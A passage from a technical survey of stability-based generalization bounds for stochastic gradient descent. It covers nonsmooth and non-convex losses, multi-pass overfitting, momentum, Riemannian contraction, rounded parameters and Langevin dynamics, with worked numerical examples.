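‖d − αg‖² ≤ ‖d‖² + 4α²L².

On the loss |w| with step size α = 0.01, two runs at 0.001 and −0.001 move past each other in one step to −0.009 and 0.009, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.018. In one dimension this growth soon stops. In many dimensions, each step can add a component at right angles to the existing difference, so the distance after T steps can be of order αL√T.

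Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, bound the expected distance by

2αL√T + 4αLT/n.

The first term doesn't depend on n. With α = 0.01, L = 1 and one pass over 10,000 examples, it equals 2, already the diameter of a unit ball. For a smooth convex loss, the whole bound would be 0.02.

They also prove a lower bound that matches up to a constant factor, using a maximum of linear functions. In a simple version, both runs start at zero and share the loss max(0, w₁, …, w_d). Zero is a valid gradient there, so a run can stay at the starting point. If the differing example in one data set moves every coordinate slightly above zero, each later step of that run lowers the largest coordinate by α. After T of these steps, T coordinates are close to −α and the runs are about α√T apart. This requires at least T dimensions.

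Getting a useful risk bound from stability requires much smaller steps and many more of them. Bassily and colleagues get an excess risk of order 1/√n by using n² steps of size R/(4Ln^1.5), and they show that their bound doesn't give this rate for any schedule with fewer than about n² steps. For n = 10,000 and R = L = 1, that is 100 million steps of size 0.00000025.

A ridge penalty makes the bound time-uniform again but doesn't restore the factor 1/n. With penalty γ, the squared distance after a shared step is at most (1 − αγ)²‖d‖² + 4α²L², so kinks alone can keep the distance at about L√(2α/γ). For α = 0.01, γ = 0.1 and L = 1, this is 0.45, compared with 2L/(γn) = 0.002 for a smooth loss. Reducing the distance to the smooth-loss value would require α to be about 2/(γn²).

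A gradient step can move two parameter vectors farther apart when it steps over a kink in the loss. A proximal step on the example's loss stops at the kink instead. The proximal step is non-expansive for every convex loss and moves the parameters by at most αL, so the smooth convex bound (2L²/n)Σαₜ holds for it even if the loss has kinks.

Some losses lie between the two cases. The slope of |w|^1.5, for instance, changes continuously but infinitely fast at zero. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* covers losses whose gradients satisfy ‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖^a for some a between 0 and 1. It still obtains optimal rates by balancing computation against stability. For these losses, the squared distance can grow by order α^(2/(1−a)) per step. With α = 0.01 and ignoring constants, 10,000 steps can add a distance of about 0.01 when a = ½, compared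 with about 1 when a = 0.

### What a second pass can do

Large distances don't make the model worse during the first pass. Each example is new when SGD uses it, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population risk. The classical analysis relies on this rather than on stability. With a step size α of order 1/√n, it gives an excess risk of order 1/√n, whether or not the loss has kinks.

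Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, prove that a second pass can destroy this guarantee. For between 2 and n passes, the worst-case excess risk is of order

α√T + 1/(αT),

up to a maximum of constant size. With α = 1/√n it reaches that maximum by the end of the second pass. The result holds for any order of the examples in each pass. Under random sampling, the same happens after about n log n steps, when SGD has probably drawn every example.

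In their construction, each example is a random half of a collection of more than 2ⁿ directions, and the loss rises if w points along a direction in that half. After n examples, there is probably some direction that belongs to none of the halves. Moving along it doesn't raise the training loss, but it raises the loss on half of all new examples. SGD can't target this direction in the first pass because it depends on examples SGD hasn't used yet. But the loss makes the parameters record each example as SGD uses it, and in the second pass the gradients move w towards that direction.

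This loss is contrived, with about 512n parameters, and the constants in the bound are small. For 34 or more passes with α = 1/√n, the printed proof gives a lower bound of only about 1/24,000 on the excess risk, which exceeds 1/√n only when n is above about 570 million. The theorem rules out a better general rate, but it is weak evidence of how much an ordinary model loses in its second epoch.

Vansover-Hager and colleagues also show that, after a single pass, the training loss can exceed the population risk by a constant. The generalization gap is then negative, because the model does worse on the examples it trained on than on new ones. Stability would limit gaps of either sign, so SGD cannot be stable here, even though the model's population risk is close to the best possible.

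Even weak smoothness prevents this collapse. If β ≤ 2/α, the convex stability bound after two passes is 4αL², or 0.04 for n = 10,000, α = 0.01 and L = 1. With α = 1/√n, this condition allows curvature up to 2√n. The exact worst-case rate for smooth losses is still open.

### Smooth losses that are not convex

If we know only that the loss is β-smooth, a shared step can multiply the distance by 1 + αβ. The sum over steps works out as it did for strongly convex losses, with −β in place of γ:

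E δ_T ≤ (2L/(βn)) · [Πₜ(1 + βαₜ) − 1].

Later steps now magnify the difference that earlier steps introduced, so the earliest draws of the differing example can have the most influence. With α = 0.01, β = L = 1 and n = 10,000, the bound exceeds 1 after about 860 steps, less than a tenth of an epoch. Zhang and colleagues prove that exponential growth is unavoidable in general. For constant step sizes, they construct a smooth loss whose uniform stability is at least exp(aT/2)/n², where a is a positive constant.

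The loss in that construction is unbounded. If the loss stays between 0 and 1, uniform stability is at most T/n, because the two runs are identical until SGD draws the differing example. For bounded losses, exponential growth can therefore make the guarantee useless after about one epoch.

For the product to grow only polynomially, the sum of the step sizes must grow no faster than log T. This is why stability bounds for non-convex losses usually assume αₜ ≤ c/t. Even then, the product is of order T^(βc). With β = c = L = 1, n = 10,000 and a million steps, the bound on the distance is 200.

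Theorem 3.12 of Hardt and colleagues gives a much better bound on the stability by using the fact that the loss lies between 0 and 1. Like the proof of Theorem 3.10, this one concedes the maximum loss difference, here 1, if SGD draws the differing example by some step t₀, which happens with probability at most t₀/n. Otherwise only later draws matter. A draw at step t adds at most 2cL/t, which the remaining steps multiply by at most about (T/t)^(βc). For the same values as before:

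| Step of the draw | Distance added | Growth by the end | Distance at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 100 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 0.00002 | 10 | 0.0002 |

Averaging over the draws after t₀ bounds the uniform stability by

t₀/n + (2L²/(β(n − 1))) · (T/t₀)^(βc).

The best t₀ is about 1,400 here. In general, the result is

((1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1)) · (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1)),

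or 0.28 in the example. The model depends little on a given example because SGD probably meets it late, when the steps are small. This is the reverse of forgetting, where early examples are the harmless ones.

Such small steps make training slow. In the example, the step sizes from step 10,000 to step 1,000,000 add up to 4.6, less than the total for the first 100 steps. Kuzborskij and Lampert replace β in the exponent with a number that depends on the curvature at the starting point and on how much the risk can still fall from there, so a good starting point gives a better bound. But under the conditions as Zhang and colleagues restate them, c can be at most about 0.0045 for β = 1 and a million steps. The parameters can then move at most 0.07L in the entire run.

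Zhang and colleagues also state a smaller upper bound than Theorem 3.12. For shuffled data, T > n and steps a/(βt), it is

2L²Tᵃ/n^(1+a),

with an extra factor of 8 log n for random sampling. With a = 1, the shuffled bound would lower the 0.28 to 0.02. It cannot be right as stated, however. Let the shared loss be −½w² for w between −½ and ½, and continue it outside as straight lines with the same slopes. The differing example adds −½w to this loss in one data set and +½w in the other, so β = L = 1. Both runs start at zero and stay there until SGD draws the differing example. If that happens in the first 999 steps, which has a probability of about 10%, they finish at least ½ away from zero on opposite sides. Their losses on the differing example then differ by at least ½, so the uniform stability is at least 0.05. The proof appears to count the 1/n chance of drawing the example twice.

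In the same example, the probability of an early enough draw is about √T/n. The bound in Theorem 3.12 scales the same way when βc = 1, so its dependence on T and n looks right for this schedule.

### Several basins

SGD can also be unstable when its update contracts almost everywhere. Park, Şimşekli and Erdogdu (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Localized ε-Covers*, study losses made of several pieces, each strongly convex and smooth. Two runs in the same piece move closer together, but a run can cross from one piece to another. They report that for such losses, after enough steps, the uniform stability can remain of constant order however large n is.

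For example, let the shared loss be ½ times the squared distance from w to the nearer of −1 and 1, and start both runs at w = 1. The differing example also has this loss in the first data set, but its loss in the second is ½(w + 1)². With step size α = 0.6, the first run never moves. The second jumps from 1 to −0.2 when it first draws the differing example, and every later step brings it closer to −1. Soon after one shuffled epoch, the runs are almost 2 apart, and their values of ½(w + 1)² differ by almost 2, for any n.

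Inside each basin, a step multiplies distances by 0.4, so SGD's earlier position within the basin has little effect after a few steps. But one example determined which basin SGD is in, and that effect is permanent.

The generalization gap is still small. Suppose a fraction q of the population has the loss ½(w + 1)². If the sample contains at least one such example, the model ends up at −1, where every example has zero loss. If it contains none, the model stays at 1, with zero training loss and a population risk of 2q. The expected gap after long training is therefore 2q(1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most 0.74/n for any q.

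The general bound of Park and colleagues does use contraction, but not through the twin runs. Let ρ be the contraction factor within the pieces. If we know which examples SGD used in its last k steps and which piece it was in each time, we can retrace those steps from the origin and arrive within ρᵏR of the final parameters. With P pieces there are at most (nP)ᵏ such histories. Each endpoint depends on at most k examples, so the other examples test it almost like new data, and a union bound covers all the endpoints at once. With probability at least 1 − p, the gap is at most

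Bk/n + B√((k log(nP) + log(2/p))/(2n)) + 2LρᵏR,

where B is the largest difference between two examples' losses at the same parameters. The bound holds at every step from k onwards, in whatever order SGD uses the examples. A change of basin lengthens the list of possible histories but does no other harm.

In the two-basin example with n = 10,000 and p = 1%, the best k is 7, which gives a bound of 0.13, although the uniform stability is 2. Slower contraction requires a longer history. With a contraction factor of 0.95, two pieces and B = L = R = 1, the best k is about 85 and the bound is 0.24. The memory length must therefore be far smaller than n for the bound to be useful.

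K-means clustering is a natural application. Each data point's loss is its squared distance to the nearest of K centres, and which centre is nearest determines the piece. Park and colleagues bound the gap by a term of order √(K/n), up to logarithmic factors. They also show that pieces of this kind can approximate any smooth loss, but the number of pieces may grow exponentially with the dimension. The bound is then of order √(d/n) again, which is too large to be useful for a network with more parameters than examples. Their method also requires a constant step size, and they don't show that the training loss is low.

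### Recent bounds for neural networks

Many earlier results that allow steps larger than c/t on non-convex losses assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least a constant positive multiple of the gap between the training loss and its minimum. The condition rules out poor local minima. Two recent papers avoid this assumption.

Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning*, add Gaussian noise to the parameters, but only in the analysis. Their bound has a flatness term, which measures how much the noise changes the loss, and a trajectory term, which limits how much information the noisy parameters contain about the data. Earlier work of this kind let the noise accumulate over the run, so the flatness term grew with training. Xiong and colleagues instead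 add fresh noise to each iterate. For bounded losses, they report a trajectory term of order 1/n and, with the best noise level, a total of order n^(−2/3). They assume only a limit on the variance of the gradients, not convexity or shrinking steps, but the trajectory term still adds up over the steps.

Their first theorem, for losses with light tails, seems not to account for how later steps magnify early differences. One example is gradient descent on the whole sample, starting from w = 0, with the loss ¼(w² − 1)² − 0.1z sin w, where z is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The sign of the sample mean of z determines whether w ends up near 1 or near −1, and the expected gap between population and training loss is about 0.07/√n. With noise of standard deviation s, the theorem's flatness term is of order s² and its trajectory term is of order 1/(ns), up to logarithms. Choosing s = n^(−1/3) would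 bound the gap by order n^(−2/3), which is smaller than the true gap for large n.

*Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui et al., 2026) applies the argument of Theorem 3.12 to the direction of the parameter vector w. A network is H-homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by c > 0 multiplies its output by c^H. Examples include networks with ReLU activations and no bias terms, and networks that normalize all but their last H layers. In two-class classification only the sign of the output matters, so the length of w is irrelevant. A step of size α has effective size α‖w‖^(H−2) when measured on the unit sphere.

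The loss they use is zero for a correct prediction and otherwise equal to the size of the output, so training shrinks the parameters. For H = 3 and steps proportional to 1/√t, a rough calculation with a constant loss ℓ on the sphere gives ‖w‖ proportional to 1/√t and an effective step size of about 1/(6ℓt). The effective steps are as small as Hardt and colleagues require, although the actual steps are much larger. When Ma and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, it trained faster and reached higher accuracy with steps proportional to 1/√t than with steps proportional to 1/t.

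The bound has the same form as the one in Theorem 3.12 and still grows with T. It also requires noisy labels and a training loss that, on the sphere, never falls below half of the lowest achievable population risk. Without this floor, ℓ could approach zero, the parameters would stop shrinking, and the effective steps would no longer fall like 1/t. The bound therefore doesn't apply to networks that fit noisy training data perfectly.

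## Momentum, other distances and rounding

Most of the results so far assume plain gradient steps, exact arithmetic and the ordinary distance between parameter vectors. In practice, SGD often uses momentum, which repeats part of the previous step, and computers round numbers. With momentum, the ordinary distance between the twin runs can grow for several steps even when they eventually come together, so we need another distance to show the contraction.

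### Two runs with momentum

Heavy-ball momentum, which Polyak introduced in 1964, adds a fraction θ of the previous step to the new one. If v is the velocity, meaning the last step taken, the update is

v ← θv − α∇f(w; zᵢ), then w ← w + v.

The next position depends on both w and v, so the update is a map on the pair. Take the loss ½λw² with a single parameter, and let d and u be the differences in position and velocity between two runs. A shared step changes them to

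d ← (1 − αλ)d + θu and u ← −αλd + θu,

with the old values of d and u on the right. The eigenvalues r of this linear map solve r² − (1 + θ − αλ)r + θ = 0. If αλ lies between (1 − √θ)² and (1 + √θ)², they are complex numbers of size √θ, so in the long run the differences shrink by √θ per step.

At θ = 0.9, this factor is 0.949 for every αλ between 0.003 and 3.8, which gives a half-life of 13 steps. Plain SGD has a half-life of 69 steps at αλ = 0.01 and 6.6 steps at αλ = 0.1. Momentum therefore speeds up forgetting in flat directions and slows it in steeper ones.

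The eigenvalues are a poor guide to the effect of a single step. Suppose that αλ = 0.1 and that a draw of the differing example has just moved one run by 1, which also gives it an extra velocity of 1. Over the next three steps, this velocity keeps moving the run away from the other, and the distance grows to 1.8, 2.34 and 2.59. The distance then falls, and the runs pass each other about nine steps after the draw. In the worst direction, one step multiplies the ordinary length of (d, u) by 1.43.

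But each step multiplies the quantity 0.1d² + 0.9u² by exactly 0.9. This quantity resembles the energy of a ball on a spring, with one term for position and one for speed. If we use its square root as the distance between the two runs, each step multiplies that distance by 0.949, and d is never more than 3.2 times as large as it.

The weights 0.1 and 0.9 depend on the curvature, which can differ from one example to the next. Suppose θ = 0.9 and SGD alternates between two examples, one with αλ = 0.1 and the other with αλ = 1.95. On either example alone, each step would eventually multiply the distance between the runs by about 0.949. When the examples alternate, the distance eventually grows by a factor of about 1.23 every two steps, whereas plain SGD would multiply it by 0.86. With momentum, eigenvalues below 1 in size on every example therefore don't guarantee contraction.

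### Stability bounds for momentum

Ramezani-Kebrya, Antonakopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *On the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum*, give a convex loss for which heavy-ball SGD has unbounded stability. The loss is linear in one parameter. Every example has slope L, except that the differing one has slope −L in the second data set. No curvature ever pulls the runs together, and their expected losses differ by

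(2αL²/n) Σⱼ (T − j)θʲ, with j running from 0 to T − 1.

For a fixed θ below 1, this is at most 1/(1 − θ) times the value for plain SGD, 2αL²T/n. It grows without limit only if T grows faster than n, in which case the plain SGD value does too, as noted in a footnote in the paper. Momentum changes the growth rate only at θ = 1, where velocity never decays and the sum is of order T².

The growth also occurs only if the parameter can range over the whole line. The paper places it between −1 and 1 and assumes that the runs never leave this interval. The first run can then move at most 2 in total, which keeps the expression below 4L/n.

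Lei and colleagues proved an upper bound in May 2026 for any θ below 1. The losses must be non-negative, convex and β-smooth, and the step size at most (1 − θ)²/(β(1 + θ)(3 − θ)), which is about 0.0025/β at θ = 0.9. The mean square distance between the runs, averaged over samples and over the choice of replaced example, is then at most

[2(1 + θ)²/(1 − θ)³ + T/((1 − θ)²n)] · (8eβα²/n) Σₜ E R̂(wₜ),

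where e is Euler's number. Taking the square root, momentum worsens the known bound for plain SGD by a factor of order 1/(1 − θ)^(3/2), or about 32 at θ = 0.9. After many epochs the second term dominates and the factor falls to 1/(1 − θ), the same as in the linear example.

This comparison uses the same α for both methods, which makes momentum look worse than it is. Under a constant gradient, heavy-ball SGD eventually moves α/(1 − θ) times the gradient per step. If we reduce its α so that both methods move at the same speed, the factor of 32 becomes about 3.

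The two findings are compatible. For fixed α and training loss, the bound of Lei and colleagues also grows without limit when T grows faster than n, and their theorem does not cover θ = 1. With step sizes proportional to 1 − θ and at least about n/(1 − θ) steps, they obtain an excess risk of order 1/√n, the same order as for plain SGD.

Their result also covers Nesterov's form of momentum, which takes the gradient at a look-ahead point. Attia and Koren constructed a smooth convex loss on which the uniform stability of Nesterov's method with full gradients worsens exponentially with the number of steps. Lei and colleagues prove that the stability of the stochastic version worsens at most polynomially when averaged over samples, but this does not rule out a much faster decline in the worst case.

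For strongly convex losses, Ramezani-Kebrya, Khisti and Liang (2021), in an earlier version of their paper, prove a time-uniform bound on uniform stability,

2αL²(β + γ) / (n[αβγ − 3θ(β + γ)]),

for α ≤ 2/(β + γ) and θ below αβγ/(3(β + γ)). With γ = 0.1, β = 1 and α = 0.5, θ must be below 0.015. No choice of constants allows more than 1/6, while 0.9 is a common setting in practice.

The triangle inequality helps explain why such limits are so low. Its bound, δₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − αγ + θ)δₜ + θδₜ₋₁, allows for the worst case, in which the carried-over velocity always pushes the runs apart, and so guarantees shrinking only for θ < αγ/2.

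With small enough steps, contraction is possible at any θ below 1. Let y = w + θv/(1 − θ), the point where a run would coast to a stop if it received no more gradients. Each update moves y by −a∇f(w; zᵢ) with a = α/(1 − θ), so y follows plain SGD except that the gradient comes from w. Let e be the distance between the two runs' values of y, and s the distance between their values of θv/(1 − θ). After a shared step on a γ-strongly convex and β-smooth loss,

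- e is at most (1 − aγ)e + aβs,
- s is at most θs + θaβ(e + s).

If α ≤ (1 − θ)²γ/(4β²), the combined distance e + (γ/(2β))s shrinks by at least the factor 1 − aγ/2. Summing the effects of drawing the differing example, as for plain SGD, then bounds the uniform stability by 9L²/(γn) for any number of steps. If the strong convexity comes from a ridge penalty, L can refer to the unpenalized loss, as it can for plain SGD. However, the step size must be very small, at most 0.00025 for γ = 0.1, β = 1 and θ = 0.9.

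Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues also trained a logistic regression with weight decay to tell two letters apart. With enough training examples, the gap in accuracy between training and new data was larger with momentum θ = 0.5 or 0.9 than without momentum. Momentum made training loss fall faster, but its benefit for test accuracy became negligible as training continued. The larger gap agrees with the direction of their bound, but their theorem requires θ below about 0.000003 at the step size and weight decay they used.

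They also propose using momentum only early in training. When they trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet images for 90 epochs, using momentum for the first 50 epochs gave the smallest generalization gap and left the validation loss essentially unchanged. However, *Towards understanding how momentum improves generalization in deep learning* (Jelassi and Li, 2022) reports that adding momentum to full gradient descent significantly improved generalization in its experiments.

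### Distances that depend on position

The energy in the heavy-ball example weights position and velocity the same way at every point. A Riemannian metric allows the weights to vary from point to point. It assigns a positive definite matrix M(w) to every point w, and a tiny displacement h from w has length √(hᵀM(w)h). The distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them. An update can contract in this distance even if it sometimes increases the ordinary distance between points.

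Kozachkov, Wensing and Slotine (2022), in *Generalization in Supervised Learning Through Riemannian Contraction*, prove that such contraction is enough for stability. Suppose that a shared step shrinks the expected distance by at least the factor 1 − αr, that the gradients used in the updates are no longer than L, and that the eigenvalues of M(w) lie between m₁ and m₂ everywhere. For twin runs from the same start, their theorem then gives a uniform stability of at most

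2χL²/(rn), where χ = √(m₂/m₁).

With the ordinary distance, χ = 1 and r = γ, which recovers the bound for plain SGD.

The proof adds up the steps as before, but converts between distances twice. A draw of the differing example moves a run by up to 2αL in ordinary distance, which is up to 2αL√m₂ in the new one. Dividing by √m₁ at the end converts back to ordinary distance. The bound therefore includes the distortion factor χ only once, however long training lasts. In the heavy-ball example, the weights 0.1 and 0.9 give χ = 3. If the eigenvalues of M have no common bounds, the guarantee no longer holds.

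Kozachkov and colleagues illustrate contraction on a non-convex loss with the Rosenbrock function, 100(x² − y)² + (x − 1)². Its curvature at x = 0, y = 1 is −398 in the x direction, so ordinary gradient steps can move nearby runs apart there. But in the curved coordinates p = x − 1 and q = 10(x² − y), the function is p² + q². If we measure distance in these coordinates and follow the steepest descent for that distance, which is called natural gradient flow, p and q both decay like e^(−2t), and any two runs approach each other at the rate r = 2.

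The ordinary distance does not show this, since two nearby runs that start around x = −1 with the same y first move about 13% farther apart. But the conversion factor χ is about 50 in the strip where x is between −1 and 1, and infinite on the whole plane. With many examples, the updates would also all have to contract in the same metric, which is usually hard to find.

Changing the metric can't always improve the bound. Kozachkov and colleagues prove that for gradient descent on kernel ridge regression (a linear model on transformed inputs with a ridge penalty), no constant metric gives a smaller χ/r than the ordinary distance.

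They also treat preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by P⁻¹ for a fixed positive definite matrix P. Their printed bound is 2L²/(γn) times √(p₂³/p₁), where p₁ and p₂ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of P. This can't be right, because replacing P = I with P = 0.01·I would make the bound 100 times smaller, when all it does is make each step 100 times larger. The calculation appears to omit P⁻¹ when bounding the update's length. Including it changes the factor to (p₂/p₁)^(3/2), which does not depend on the overall scale of P.

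Gradient descent on a loss with several separate minima can't contract everywhere in any metric, because runs that start at different minima stay there. Kozachkov and colleagues show that contraction within one basin is enough for the generalization guarantee if the basin is large enough to hold both of the runs being compared. The published version, *Generalization as Dynamical Robustness* (2023), adds stability bounds for wide neural networks.

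### Rounded parameters

Computers store each parameter to limited precision. In their June 2026 paper, Shin and Park model this with a grid of spacing Δ. The parameters start on the grid, and each step rounds every coordinate of α∇f to a multiple of Δ, then subtracts the result from the parameters. Their theorems cover convex losses with bounded gradients, and most also require the losses to be smooth.

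In one dimension, rounding to the nearest multiple of Δ keeps a shared step non-expansive for α < 2/β. Suppose the runs are kΔ apart. Their exact updates differ by less than 2kΔ, and rounding adds at most Δ to that difference. The rounded difference is a multiple of Δ, so it is at most 2kΔ, and the runs remain at most kΔ apart.

With two or more parameters this argument fails, because changing one parameter can push another's update over a rounding threshold. In Shin and Park's construction, two runs use the same example. One is at the origin, where the update to the first coordinate is just below Δ/2 and rounds to zero, so the run stays there. The other is one grid spacing lower in the second coordinate, where the update to the first coordinate is just above Δ/2 and rounds to Δ, so the run moves by Δ at every step.

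In full gradient descent, rounding can greatly magnify the effect of changing one example, even with a single parameter w. Let the loss be −zLw with z equal to 0 or 1, so that each exact update is αL times the share of ones in the sample. If α = 0.001, L = 1 and Δ = 0.001, a sample with 5,000 ones out of 10,000 gives an update of exactly Δ/2. Shin and Park round ties to the even multiple, here zero, so w never moves. Changing one 0 in the sample to a 1 raises the update just above Δ/2, and w then moves by Δ at every step. After 1,000 steps the losses at z = 1 differ by 1, compared with 0.0001 in exact arithmetic.

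Uniform stability is therefore of order T, whatever n is. The true generalization gap is much smaller because a random sample rarely lands on the threshold. If z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, this happens with probability about 0.008, and the expected gap is 0.002, compared with 0.000025 in exact arithmetic. Shin and Park prove that when examples take only two values, the worst-case gap is of order T/√n, compared with T/n for exact gradient descent.

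SGD avoids this particular problem because most of its steps don't use the differing example. In one dimension, its uniform stability is at most (2αL + Δ)LT/n. In two or more dimensions, a single draw of that example can make the two runs separate steadily, and the bound becomes 8αL²T · min(1, T/n). This is of order T²/n during the first n steps and of order T afterwards. Both rates are the best possible in the worst case. The table uses the same values of α, L, Δ, n and T as the example above.

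| Training method | Growth for T below n | Uniform stability |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient descent, exact | T/n | at most 0.0002 |
| Full gradient descent, nearest rounding | T | 1 or more in the worst case |
| SGD, nearest rounding, one parameter | T/n | at most 0.0003 |
| SGD, nearest rounding, two or more parameters | T²/n | at most 0.8 |

Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random so that the rounded value is correct on average. A tiny change in the gradient then rarely changes the rounded update, so full gradient descent again has a stability bound that falls with n. But rounding many coordinates at random can push two nearby runs apart, and Shin and Park show that the generalization gap can grow with the number of parameters after just one step. For SGD with a million parameters and the same values as before, their upper bound on uniform stability is about 0.14.

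The model simplifies real training by assuming exact gradients before rounding and a uniform grid, whereas the spacing of floating-point numbers grows with their size. It also leaves out the high-precision copy of the parameters that low-precision training often keeps so that small updates can accumulate.

Shin and Park's theorems do not cover strongly convex losses, so they don't establish how much of the time-uniform bound still holds under rounding. With nearest rounding, geometric forgetting can stop before two runs meet. For example, on the loss ½γw², any update smaller than Δ/2 rounds to zero, so a run stops once it is within Δ/(2αγ) of the minimum. Two runs can stop on opposite sides of the minimum, almost Δ/(αγ) apart. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, that is nearly 20 grid spacings, and further training on the same loss will never remove the difference.

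## Non-convex losses with added noise

When a loss has several basins, one example can determine which basin SGD ends up in, and later steps may never reverse that effect. Random noise added to every update can reverse it by occasionally moving the parameters from one basin to another. After many such moves, the parameters depend very little on where they started.

In the earlier two-basin example, with minima at −1 and 1 and step size 0.6, the differing example permanently moves the second run from 1 to −1. Suppose every step also adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. The table gives rough estimates for n = 10,000. The last column shows how much the differing example raises the long-run probability of being in the left basin.

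| Noise s | Steps between changes of basin | Effect of the differing example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 0.0005 |
| 0.25 | 8,000 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.5 |

With the weakest noise, no real training run lasts long enough to reach the long-run value. One run would stay near 1 and the other near −1, as they do without noise.

### Forgetting in distribution

The most studied form of noisy SGD is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), with the update

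w ← w − α∇f(w; zᵢ) + √(2α/κ) ξ.

Here ξ is a fresh standard Gaussian vector, and κ is the inverse temperature, so a larger κ means less noise. Under random sampling, this is a Markov chain because the next parameters depend only on the current ones and new randomness. Such a chain may have a stationary distribution, meaning one that doesn't change after another step. If the chain approaches it geometrically from every starting point, the distribution of the final parameters hardly depends on the starting point or the early updates.

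The distributions of two runs can converge even if the runs themselves do not. For example, two runs on ½w² with independent noise never settle at the same point, but their distributions soon become practically identical. This is enough for uniform stability, which compares expected losses. If the loss has slope at most L, uniform stability is at most L times the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of final parameters. This distance is the smallest average distance between paired parameters over all couplings of the two distributions.

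Zhu and colleagues bound this distance with a three-part recipe, based on a theorem by Rudolf and Schweizer about perturbed Markov chains:

- Contraction. If two runs train on the same data from w and w′, the Wasserstein distance between their distributions after t steps is at most Cqᵗ‖w − w′‖, for some constant C and some q below 1.
- Size control. The parameters stay bounded on average.
- One-step difference. From the same w, one step on S and one step on S′ lead to distributions at most g/n apart, where g may depend on the typical size of w.

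The last part holds because SGD draws the differing example with probability only 1/n. To combine the parts, consider again the chain of runs that use S′ for the first t steps and S afterwards. Moving the switch by one step changes the distribution by at most g/n at that moment, and at most Cqᵀ⁻ᵗg/n of this is left at the end. Summing over t bounds the Wasserstein distance by

Cg/(n(1 − q)).

For projected SGD on strongly convex losses, C = 1, q = 1 − αγ and g = 2αL, which gives 2L/(γn) again.

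Size control matters when no L bounds the gradients, because a step on the differing example can then be very long if w is far out. The usual condition is dissipativity, which requires

⟨∇f(w; z), w⟩ ≥ m‖w‖² − b

for some positive m and b. Far from the origin, the gradient step then points inward. For SGLD in d dimensions, the mean squared length of w changes in one step by

−2α⟨∇R̂(w), w⟩ + α²E‖∇f(w; zᵢ)‖² + 2αd/κ.

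If gradients grow at most linearly with w and α is small, the inward pull in the first term outweighs the other two terms once w is large. Zhou and Chen (2026) start from the same balance in *RELTA-SGLD* and point out that it can fail when gradients grow faster than linearly. On the loss w⁴/4 with α = 0.01, for example, a gradient step multiplies w by 1 − 0.01w². Beyond |w| = 14.2, each step overshoots the origin and lands farther from it. They therefore scale the gradient down, but only far from the origin, so ordinary training steps don't change.

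### Mirrored noise

Contraction is the difficult part on a non-convex loss. If the two runs share their noise, the noise cancels when we subtract one run from the other, so their difference changes as it would from the same two positions without noise. In the two-basin example, runs at 0.01 and −0.01 move to 0.604 and −0.604 plus the same noise, and their distance grows sixtyfold. Shared noise may later carry both runs into one basin, but a bound derived by tracking the distance step by step can't account for this.

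We can relate the noise in the two runs differently, provided that each run on its own still receives Gaussian noise. Reflection coupling mirrors the noise along the line between the runs, so when the noise moves one run towards the other, it moves the other towards the first. At right angles to that line, both receive the same noise. The distance r between the runs then fluctuates randomly and can reach zero even while the loss pushes them apart. Once they meet, we give them the same noise in every direction, so they stay together.

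The runs must also not drift so far apart that they never meet. Suppose the loss gradients have norm at most L and training adds weight decay at rate ρ. When the runs are a distance r apart, the loss gradients can push them apart with strength at most 2L, while weight decay pulls them together with strength ρr. The pull is stronger than the push once r exceeds 2L/ρ, so the runs keep getting new chances to meet.

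Even so, the mean of r may rise for a while, so the proof tracks the mean of g(r), where g is now an increasing function that flattens out as r grows. Random fluctuations in r lower this mean. For example, if r moves from 1 to either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, its mean stays at 1 but the mean of √r falls from 1 to 0.97. Andreas Eberle showed how to choose g so that the mean of g(r) shrinks geometrically.

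In *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings*, Farghly and Rebeschini (2021) combine the two couplings. When a mini-batch contains only shared examples, they mirror the noise and get a contraction. When it contains the differing example, they share the noise, and the distance grows by at most 2αL. Adding up these changes in distance as before gives a bound that does not grow with T. The mini-batch must be smaller than the data set, since otherwise every step would use the differing example.

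Zhu and colleagues prove contraction in another way, which also allows non-Gaussian noise with finite variance and a density that is positive everywhere. If two runs are at any two points in a bounded region, their distributions after one step overlap, and a coupling can make them land on the same point with probability equal to the overlap. The resulting stability bound is of order b/n for mini-batches of size b, but the overlap can be tiny. For example, two Gaussians in 100 dimensions with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, and centers that differ by 1 in each coordinate, overlap by only 6 × 10⁻⁷. Brown (2026), in *Implications of weak convergence rates of Markov transition kernels*, warns that such arguments can degenerate in high dimensions and notes that convergence bounds based on weaker distances scale better.

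### How large the constants are

Farghly and Rebeschini first treat an idealized SGLD in which gradient and noise act continuously while each mini-batch is in use. Let A = exp(2κL²(β − ρ)/ρ²), for weight decay ρ below β. Their memory length, measured in training time αT, is

D = A · 8(κL²/ρ + 1)/ρ,

and for mini-batches of size b, uniform stability is at most

4L²A(D + 1) · b/(n − b)

for any length of training. (One printed formula takes the smaller of A and 1 where the proof needs the larger, so the figures here use the larger.)

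With L = β = κ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, A is e¹⁸⁰, or about 10⁷⁸. It enters the bound twice, once through the memory length and once in converting g(r) back to ordinary distance, so the bound is about 8 × 10¹⁵⁹/n. No data set could be large enough to make it useful, although it has the right dependence on n and T.

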